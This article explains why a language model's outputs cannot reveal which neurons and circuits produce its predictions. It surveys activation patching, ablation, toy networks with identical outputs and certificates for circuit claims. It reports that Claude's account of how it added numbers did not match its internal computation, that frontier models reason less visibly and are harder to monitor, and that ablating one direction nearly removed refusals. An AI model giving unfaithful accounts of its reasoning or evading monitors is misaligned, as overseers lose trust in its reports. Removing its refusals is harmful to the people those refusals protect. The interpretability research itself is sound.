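# Why input-output behaviour does not reveal which neurons and circuits drive a language model's predictions

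## What does it mean to locate the neurons behind a prediction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training starts with random numbers in the network and gradually adjusts them, over trillions of predictions, to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers don't write the rules the model follows, so they can test what it does long before they can explain how it does it.

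Behavioural analysis studies a language model using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers vary the prompt and record the text or probabilities the model produces, including anything it writes about its own reasoning. Chang and Bergen (2023) surveyed more than 250 such studies in *Language Model Behavior*, limiting the survey to English and to models before task-specific fine-tuning. They treated each model as a black box that maps input text to probabilities over output text.

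The other way is to study the numbers the network computes between input and output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares prompting to behavioural psychology and this second approach to neuroscience. Unlike a neuroscientist, a researcher who has a model's parameters can record every unit on every run and change any of them. The recordings alone explain very little, because a large model produces so many numbers that researchers still have to work out which ones mattered.

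### From "The parents" to "are"

The prompt "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this pair as an example of subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Subject-verb agreement is a common test case because two nearly identical prompts need different answers.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000 entries. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Nearly all current language models use some version of this design, called a transformer. In pythia-1b, the small open model analysed in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues,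 2026), each vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 16 layers.

At each token position the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. Written out for layer $i$, in a common version of the design, it is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ from its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron.

Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "The parents", the plural noun is already the last token, so little information has to move. In "The keys to the cabinet", the last token is "cabinet", and the information that "keys" is plural has to move three positions before it can affect the verb.

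The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and uses the outcomes to scale a set of fixed vectors, which it adds up:

$$m = \sum_u n_u w_u$$

Each $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron, and $w_u$ is the vector that this neuron writes into the stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls any single coordinate of a layer's output a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for a value taken just after the nonlinearity. The narrower sense is preferable because of what the nonlinearity does. In a purely linear network, one could rotate all the coordinates of an internal vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get exactly the same outputs, so no single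 coordinate would mean anything in particular. Applying a nonlinear function to each number separately rules out such arbitrary rotations, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that an individual neuron has a distinct role. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each layer, or 131,072 in all, and 128 attention heads.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For the choice between "are" and "is" only two of them matter, and the usual measure is the logit difference:

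$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

The second equality holds because softmax divides every token's share by the same total, which cancels. Anything that raises both verbs' scores equally, such as a general boost to verbs, also cancels. On bare prompts like "The guard", Yao and colleagues measured an average gap of 6.49 in favour of the correct verb, which typically makes it about 660 times as probable as the wrong one. With a phrase between the noun and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", the gap fell to 3.48, or a factor of about 32.

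The residual stream is a sum, and the step from there to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling, so the logit difference splits into one direct contribution from each head and each neuron. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, computed these contributions for agreement in another small model and found that a single neuron, number 2069, accounted for the largest share of the layer 13 MLP's contribution. This is not enough to locate the neurons behind the prediction, because a direct contribution covers only what a head or neuron writes straight to the output. An early neuron may have almost no direct contribution and still matter a great deal because later neurons depend on it.

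### A claim about what would have happened

Localising a prediction means claiming that particular components inside the network produce it. A component is any part a researcher can single out and change, such as a neuron, an attention head or the output of a whole layer.

Yao and colleagues report that neuron 3793 in layer 5 of pythia-1b has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns. It looks like a plural detector, but the averages don't show whether it affects the model's choice of "are". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) offers a comparison with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of the word. Neuron 3793 could likewise carry a trace of plurality that nothing downstream depends on.

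Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an event depends causally on another if it would have happened given the other and would not have happened without it. By this account, a neuron's activation is a cause of a prediction if the prediction would have changed had the activation been different on the same prompt. Researchers can test this by running the same prompt through the same parameters twice and changing only that activation the second time.

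That alteration is an intervention. The researcher sets an internal activation to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run on from there. Mueller and colleagues write the result as an indirect effect,

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $m$ the output measure, $z$ the component, $z_1$ its natural value and $z_2$ the value written in. Let $x$ be "The parents", $m$ the logit difference and $z$ neuron 3793, and suppose that writing in −0.1 lowers the logit difference from 6.5 to 6.0. The indirect effect is then 0.5. The neuron matters for this prediction, and "are" still wins comfortably. (The 6.5 and 6.0 are invented for the illustration.)

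The researcher has the most freedom in choosing $z_2$. It can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value that the component takes on another input such as "The parent". Copying a value from another run is known as activation patching. When the purpose is to remove a component's normal signal, the intervention is an ablation. These choices can give different answers, so a localisation claim always depends on the prompts, the measure and the replacement value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating a set of parts changes the output, the result establishes an effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, but "not yet a unique localisation". Some other set of parts might pass the same test.

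Few predictions depend on a single neuron, so researchers usually look for a circuit: a subgraph of the model's components and their connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes, which makes sense because a neuron may matter at "keys" but not at "cabinet".

The circuit that Yao and colleagues propose for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b is very small. It has ten neurons at the subject, including neuron 3793, that all respond to plural nouns. Attention head 7 in layer 13 carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight more neurons there adjust the scores of the verb forms. Five of those eight favour the ungrammatical verb, so nobody designing an agreement mechanism would include them, and ablating all five increases the correct verb's lead in score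 by about a quarter.

They tested the circuit with two interventions on sentences like "The guard near the doctors". Replacing the circuit's activations with averages cut the logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Replacing them with the values from the twin sentence, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, took the difference to −2.29, so the other verb now had the higher logit. This shift was 83% of the change that swapping the subject itself would have made. For bare prompts like "The parents", the two percentages were lower, at 67% and 78% respectively.

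This is strong evidence that the circuit matters, but weaker evidence that it is the whole mechanism. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, and they say the circuit is incomplete because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to recover the behaviour almost fully.

### What the model does, how, and with which parts

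The neuroscientist David Marr argued that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices using a procedure for carrying digits, and that procedure runs on gears or transistors.

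Chang and Bergen apply this scheme to language models, matching behavioural studies roughly to the computational level and studies of internal mechanisms to the algorithmic level. They treat the two as separate kinds of inquiry and name causal links between them as a goal for the field. They reserve the implementation level for physical circuits and the neuron-level rules of training. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, instead put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, and they count some behavioural experiments, such as the study of systematic errors, as evidence about algorithms. They concede that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation.

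Ku and colleagues' division is more helpful for locating neurons, even if it is blurred. Chang and Bergen's division puts the procedure and the parts under a single heading, "mechanism", although one can change without the other.

Tests of inputs and outputs can directly establish that the model gives "are" a higher score than "is" after a plural subject.

A language model could use several different algorithms to predict "are" after "The parents". It might detect whether the subject is singular or plural and carry that information to the verb. It might copy the number of the nearest noun, or rely on word pairs that were common in its training text. After "The keys to the cabinet", the subject rule predicts "are" and the nearest-noun rule predicts "is", so behavioural tests can eliminate some algorithms, at least when somebody thinks of the right prompt.

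Different parts of a model may carry out the same algorithm at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues examined saved copies of pythia-1b from several stages. After 2,000 steps, the model got 99.0% of their test pairs right, and head 7 in layer 15 did the most to carry the subject's number. At the end of training, 141,000 steps later, it got 94.8% right, and the head in layer 13 did the most. The broad procedure may well have been the same throughout: detect the number, move it, pick the verb. The two accuracy scores alone could not have shown that the main head had changed.

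Research on internals makes a similar split. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition with two tracks. In one, entrants look for the circuit behind a behaviour. In the other, they look for where the network holds a given variable of a proposed algorithm. For subject-verb agreement, that variable could be whether the subject is singular or plural. Entries in both tracks are judged by intervening on the network's components.

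Millière and Buckner hold that input-output mappings are insufficient evidence about the mechanism that connects inputs to outputs. This is hard to dispute for a handful of prompts, but less obvious for a very large number of well-chosen ones, or for someone who already knows the network's architecture. The central question is therefore whether any number of inputs and outputs is enough to determine which neurons and circuits produced "are", and, where it is not, how far to trust the methods that intervene inside the network.

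## What can tests of inputs and outputs show about a language model?

One correct prediction is weak evidence about a model, because several rules can lead to the same word. Behavioural tests therefore rely on comparisons in which researchers change one thing in the input or the candidate output and keep the rest fixed.

The simplest test uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in a single word and only one of which is grammatical, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". The researcher counts the item as correct if the model gives the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Some verbs complicate the comparison because the vocabulary splits "admires" into two tokens and keeps "admire" whole. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, handled this by adding up the log-probabilities of the pieces. The model is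 never asked a question about grammar, so misunderstanding a question can't cause it to fail.

A template can turn one test pair into thousands by varying the words. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a template made up of "The", an adjective, a noun, up to three phrases such as "near the cabinet", and a verb. It fills these slots from 25 adjectives, 40 subject nouns, 88 nouns for the phrases and 180 verb pairs, which gives 2,800 test pairs. Another version replaces the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs". Ordinary text can't have taught a model which verbs usually follow "wugs", so success on this version counts against the explanation that the model relies on familiar word pairs.

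A model can fail a test because of how the template is worded. Chang and Bergen describe tests of factual knowledge in which models fill in blanks, such as "Dante was born in _". Models completed more facts correctly when researchers found better sentences to put the blank in, so a wrong answer to one template is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Researchers can also edit the prompt and check whether the prediction changes as it should. *Learning from Context* (2026), which tests a type of diffusion-based text model, changes only "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here". The preferred verb should then switch from "is" to "are", and the model gets credit only if it prefers the right verb both before and after the edit. This is stricter than scoring each sentence separately, because a model that always prefers "is" would get half the sentences right but none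 of the pairs.

Changing "key" to "keys" is a causal experiment on the prompt. The edit can alter every activation at that position and at all later ones, so the experiment shows that the predicted verb depends on the word, but not how information about the word reached the prediction.

### Separating rules with a distractor noun

In "The secretaries near the cars", the noun "cars" is a distractor because it comes between the subject and the verb but doesn't affect the verb's correct form. Predicting "are" here is easy because both nouns are plural, so either one leads to the right answer. Useful prompts have nouns that differ in number, like "The keys to the cabinet". The table includes two more rules alongside the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule.

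| Prompt | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun | Always choose "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secretary near the car | is | is | is | is |
| The secretary near the cars | is | are | is | is |
| The secretaries near the car | are | is | are | is |
| The secretaries near the cars | are | are | are | is |
| Behind the car the secretaries near the desk | are | is | is | is |

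The first four prompts can rule out the nearest-noun rule but not the first-noun rule, because the subject comes first in all of them. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) avoids this problem by starting each sentence with a prepositional phrase, so the subject is the second of three nouns. The last row of the table follows that pattern, and only the subject rule predicts "are" there.

Michaelov and Arnett scored the conditions separately on copies of small models saved during training, with ten training runs for each model size. At first the models almost always preferred "is", the more frequent verb. Between roughly 128 and 512 training steps, they became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. When that noun was plural, accuracy rose for plural subjects and fell for singular ones. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions. The researchers didn't need access to the models' internals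 to find these changes, but they did need to score the conditions separately, because average accuracy showed little of the pattern.

A trained model need not follow any one column exactly. In a study of eleven models with between about 120 million and 4 billion parameters, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, used 192 sentences of the form "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". They varied the number of the subject, the number of the distractor and whether the verb was grammatical, which makes eight conditions. Their measure was surprisal,

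$$s = -\log_2 P(\text{verb} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

so that each extra bit means half the probability. Grammatical verbs averaged 5.5 bits and ungrammatical ones 11.3.

With a singular subject and a singular distractor, the ungrammatical "were" had about 7.2 bits more surprisal than "was", which makes it roughly 150 times less probable. A plural distractor reduced the gap by 2.3 bits, leaving "were" about 30 times less probable. The nearest noun therefore affected the models' predictions but didn't determine them, since "was" remained more probable. The effect can't come only from which verbs tend to follow "posters" directly, because "unsurprisingly" stands between the distractor and the verb.

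People show a similar effect, reading the ungrammatical verb faster after a plural distractor. In a second experiment, the verb was inside a relative clause and the distractor came before the clause. The models' predictions differed from one another, and none matched the human pattern. A regularity that holds for one sentence structure may not hold for another, and only more testing can show whether it does.

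None of these results identifies a head or a neuron, because the rules they test only relate prompts to verbs. For example, a plural distractor makes "were" more probable, but still less probable than the singular verb. One network could produce this with a head that carries the subject's number and a second, weaker head that carries the distractor's. Another could use a single head that attends mostly to the subject and a little to the distractor. The surprisal values would fit either network. Von der Malsburg and Padó also found that verb surprisals from the two larger models in one family, XGLM, correlated at 0.98, although one has 1.7 billion parameters and the other 2.9 billion. We can't identify the parts responsible in either model from behaviour that similar.

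For many purposes, it doesn't matter which neurons and circuits drive a model's predictions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model mostly wants to know when it fails, and behavioural tests are good at finding those failures. Chang and Bergen describe fill-in-the-blank models that completed "A robin is not a" with "bird", and agreement error rates above 30% for rare verbs in grammatical but meaningless sentences. Those models date from before 2023, so their scores are little evidence of how current models perform, but the same tests can still be used. They require only sending prompts and reading replies, so they work on models whose developers keep the parameters private. Tests that compare exact probabilities also require the developer to expose those probabilities.

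### Scores for each word of the prompt

Input attribution gives every token in a prompt a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The most direct version removes or replaces token $i$ and records the change in the logit difference:

$$s_i = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x_{\setminus i})$$

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, use only a model's inputs and outputs. They run the model on many altered copies of an input and fit a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as scores for how much each part of the input influences the output.

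Researchers who have the parameters can use gradients. If $e_i$ is the vector that stands for token $i$ at the bottom of the network, a common score is

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_i}$$

which estimates how much the logit difference would fall if that vector shrank to zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

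Although the calculation runs backwards through every layer, the result doesn't show what each layer contributed. The chain rule adds up the influence of every route from the token to the output, and the total doesn't record how much came from each route. If two networks compute the same $\Delta$ from every possible set of input vectors, their gradients with respect to those vectors are identical, whatever heads and neurons they contain. A high score for "secretaries" therefore locates a cause in the prompt. To score components, a researcher has to take gradients with respect to internal activations, which is a different measurement with similar arithmetic.

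### When a model explains itself

Another approach is to ask the model how it reached an answer. The reply is also an output, so other evidence is needed to check whether it is true.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. The researchers also traced the computation with an attribution graph, which maps how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, ending in a feature for sums near 92. The other worked like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

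An intervention supports the lookup. The same feature was active when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, and replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model did not carry a 1 is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms. This makes the method better at finding steps than at ruling them out. Still, nothing in the trace matches the explanation Claude gave. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

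Claude wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. Steps written before an answer can help produce it, because the model takes them in as input. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in the open model Olmo-3-7B at several stages of the training that follows next-word prediction. Blocking attention to written statements about carrying changed the model's later predictions more after the final stage than after the earliest. Dalton could also read carry values from the network's activations with a simple classifier, but copying in activations from a problem with the opposite carry never gave the expected answer in 64 attempts. The model may store the carry in a form that the intervention missed, or it may not use the carry.

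Language models also need written steps less than they did. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

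Explanations can be useful even when they don't describe the mechanism. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, another language model, then predicts its verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the observer's accuracy, the score is

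$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, by about 2 to 4 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, on the principle of not taking active measures, and then swerved when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians.

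This test is behavioural too, and it would not have detected the problem with Claude's addition. Carrying the 1 gives the same sums as combining an estimate with a last digit wherever the model adds correctly, so an observer who believed that the model carries the 1 would still predict those answers correctly.

Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their own processing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that real introspection is unlikely because language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that a change of wording can shift a model's reports about its own state while its functional state stays the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises similar doubts but cites studies in which training made self-reports more accurate, so some of the failures may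 come from how models are trained.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the internals behind a model's decision with those behind its report of how it decided. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for the open model Qwen3-32B. They trained them on choices made for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, a question they never trained it on. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its actual choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

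They then built 32 pairs of models on these two versions and used integrated gradients to score the internal parts of the new adapters, once for choosing and once for reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks also relied most on layer 38, while in the inaccurate ones the choices relied most on layer 49. Accurate reports therefore tended to share internal parts with the decisions they described. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. The preferences were also far simpler than most things people would want a model to explain, and Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to reports that nobody can check.

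## Can two networks behave alike and compute differently?

Two small networks, A and B, each take in a number $x$ and pass it to two neurons. All four neurons compute $\max(0, x)$, which equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A outputs the first neuron's activation and ignores the second. Network B outputs half of each:

$$A(x) = 1 \cdot n_1 + 0 \cdot n_2 \qquad B(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} n_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} n_2$$

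When $x$ is 2, both networks output 2, and they agree on every other number too. An ablation tells them apart.

| | Output at $x = 2$ | With neuron 1 set to zero | With neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Network B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and B give the same output for every input. Any rule that uses only inputs and outputs to work out which neurons a network depends on must therefore give the same answer for both, however many inputs are tested. But A depends entirely on neuron 1 and B doesn't, so the rule must be wrong about at least one of them.

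Recording the neurons' activations doesn't distinguish the networks either, because all four are 2. The networks differ only in the weights from the neurons to the output. With two neurons, anyone can see the difference in those weights. In a model with many layers and over 100,000 neurons, it is very hard to tell from the weights what silencing one neuron would do, so researchers silence it and measure the effect on the output.

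### How much the inside can vary

Network A may look contrived, since one of its neurons does nothing. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that the same freedom is very large in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix and then by another:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\, x$$

Here $Q$ can be any invertible matrix, so rotating the hidden activations $W_1 x$ is only one of many changes that leave the output the same. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every setting of the weights that solves a task with the lowest possible error. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and they chose weights that still solved the task but made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. Two networks with the same hidden activations can also compute different functions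 if their second matrices differ.

They obtained a similar result with a nonlinear network that had 1,024 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits. After training it, they reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping its predicted digit the same for every training image. They also used changes that preserve a nonlinear network's outputs exactly, such as adding a neuron with no outgoing weight, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. The first change can turn a single neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$ into network A, and the second turns it into network B.

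Training doesn't choose among these solutions at random, so knowing how developers trained a network might narrow the possibilities. Braun and colleagues found some support for this in linear networks, where the solutions least affected by random noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Selecting for robustness to input noise or accuracy on new data doesn't have this effect. However, even the solutions least affected by weight noise can differ by a rotation of their hidden activations, which moves the same information onto different neurons.

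Many training methods penalise the sum of squared weights, but this penalty can similarly fail to favour either network in the toy pair. Suppose A's idle neuron has no incoming weight, and all four weights in B are $1/\sqrt{2}$. Both networks still compute $\max(0, x)$, and the squared weights add up to 2 in each.

### A loop and a chain

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks whose wiring differs much more than that of A and B. One is recurrent, meaning its four on-off units feed back into one another. At each step, a unit reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is set by a coin flip at every update, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability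 0.697.

The tester sets unit 1, waits two steps, and then reads unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain. In both networks the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units start in.

To see why, write "off" as $+1$ and "on" as $-1$. The odd-or-even rule then amounts to multiplying the three values a unit reads, and noise multiplies the result by a random sign $Z$. After two steps, the recurrent network's output is

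$$S_1(2) = Z_1(2)\,Z_2(1)\,Z_3(1)\,Z_4(1) \cdot S_1(0)^3\, S_2(0)^2\, S_3(0)^2\, S_4(0)^2$$

The squares all equal 1 and the cube equals $S_1(0)$, so the output is the input times four random signs. Their product averages $0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.155$. In the chain, the output is the input times two random signs that each average 0.394, so their product also averages $0.394^2 = 0.155$.

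The networks differ in integrated information, written $\varphi$, which one theory equates with consciousness. Roughly, $\varphi$ measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states disappears when one cuts the system in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain, whose first unit has no inputs, so cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing. The theory is controversial, but He and colleagues use $\varphi$ only as an example of a property that depends on a network's inner workings.

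This pair is easier to tell apart than A and B. The two networks' outputs have different probabilities after one step or three, so a tester could distinguish them by trying other delays. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin for any single delay, made by giving each time step its own copy of the units. They don't claim that one twin matches at every delay. A tester could also record the interior units. Recording one gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

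### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues use the twins to introduce a general measure of what an experiment can establish. They call the rule that takes a network from one state to the next its mechanism, $\theta$. A claim about the mechanism might be that $\varphi$ is above zero, or that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer. The information distance is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

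where $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the possible results when the researcher runs trial type $a$ on mechanism $\theta$. The KL term measures how strongly one such result favours the true mechanism over the rival, on average. The infimum picks the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum lets the researcher choose the best mix $w$ of trial types.

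For the twin networks, we can test the claim that the recurrent network's $\varphi$ is above zero. The chain is a rival for which this claim is false. If the only allowed trials set the input and read the output two steps later, both networks produce each result with the same probability, so every KL term is zero, and so is $D^*$.

A certificate is a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. At an error level $\alpha$ of 5%, it asserts a false claim with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. When $D^*$ is zero, the certificate can't assert a true claim more than 5% of the time either. When $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

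$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues also give a test that approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks. At the 5% level, it asserts the claim once an average over all mechanisms explains the data 20 times better than the best mechanism that would make the claim false.

The required number of trials depends heavily on how close the claim is to being false. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. The formula gives a minimum of about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

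Quantities such as $\varphi$ can also jump when the mechanism changes very slightly. Near such a jump, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still take many trials to certify. Among 5,241 true claims that $\varphi$ exceeded half a bit, the most demanding 1% needed at least 880 times as many trials as the median claim. Partial access to a network can also make a claim impossible to certify. When He and colleagues left one of four units unrecorded, networks whose $\varphi$ differed by up to 1.13 bits could produce exactly the same one-step data.

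### Equal accuracy, different heads

The twins are artificial, so He and colleagues also examined networks that had learned a task. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of six bits had contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers then used activation patching to find which units carried the running answer. After a network processed a three-bit prefix, they replaced the activations of a chosen set of units with those from another prefix, then gave the network three more bits. The patch succeeded if the network gave the answer that the other prefix called for. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units for which patching succeeded more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

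For language models, the researchers used indirect-object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A second prompt repeats "Mary" instead, so the correct answer is "John". The researchers copied the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last token from the run on one prompt into the run on the other, and checked whether the model switched its preferred name.

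They ran this test on ten versions of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 144 attention heads. The versions differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%.

| Smallest set of heads that carries the answer on over 90% of prompts | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
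| Five heads (smallest set found, and no pair is enough) | 1 |

A count like this depends on the threshold, because a head that drops from 91% to 89% changes the count from one to two or more. But the differences between runs were much larger than that, with the best single head carrying the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. The same search on subject-verb agreement found sets of two to four heads, depending on the run.

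The number of heads that carried the answer also changed during training. In the run with the most saved copies, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads found to carry the answer changed size twelve times and ranged from one head to five.

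These results are weaker evidence than the toy pair because two models with similar accuracy don't necessarily compute the same function. They may fail on different prompts and assign different probabilities, so a thorough study of their outputs might have given some clue to the number of heads. The experiments do show that accuracy, the usual summary of behaviour, is a poor guide to that number. They also patched only attention heads at the last token, which left out the MLPs and all computation at earlier positions.

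Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Researchers often estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the circuit if the estimate clears a threshold. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 90%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a circuit just below the threshold will often appear to pass. He et al. tested this on GPT-2 small and five models with the same design. When a circuit's true rate was half a percentage point too low, estimates from 100 prompts led to its acceptance 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time.

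In the Pythia runs, using estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims being accepted 38% of the time when the claims were false by at most two points. Across all 855 false claims tested there, the rate was 12%, so the 38% figure isn't a general error rate for circuit research. With the certificates, those false claims were accepted in 163 of 171,000 simulated audits, or about 0.1%.

He and colleagues tried the certificates on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim and its expected cost before testing it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. Three of the models named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to do this, while the models in the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three.

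Showing that no smaller set of heads would be enough takes far more trials than showing that one small set is, because it requires testing every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

The method also works for components other than heads. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream cut refusals to at most 1.4%. Certifying that such a direction existed took no more than 200 live tests per model. These certificates limit the risk of error only for the stated claim, intervention and population of prompts. They don't show that the chosen heads or direction are the whole mechanism.

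### Different algorithms or different parts?

A network that needs three heads may run a different algorithm from a network that needs one, or it may spread the same algorithm over more heads. Ablation results can differ even when the algorithm is the same. For example, a third toy network that outputs its second neuron and ignores the first runs the same procedure as network A with the neurons swapped, but ablating neuron 1 affects only network A's output. To show that two networks run different algorithms, a researcher has to find a difference in the intermediate quantities they compute.

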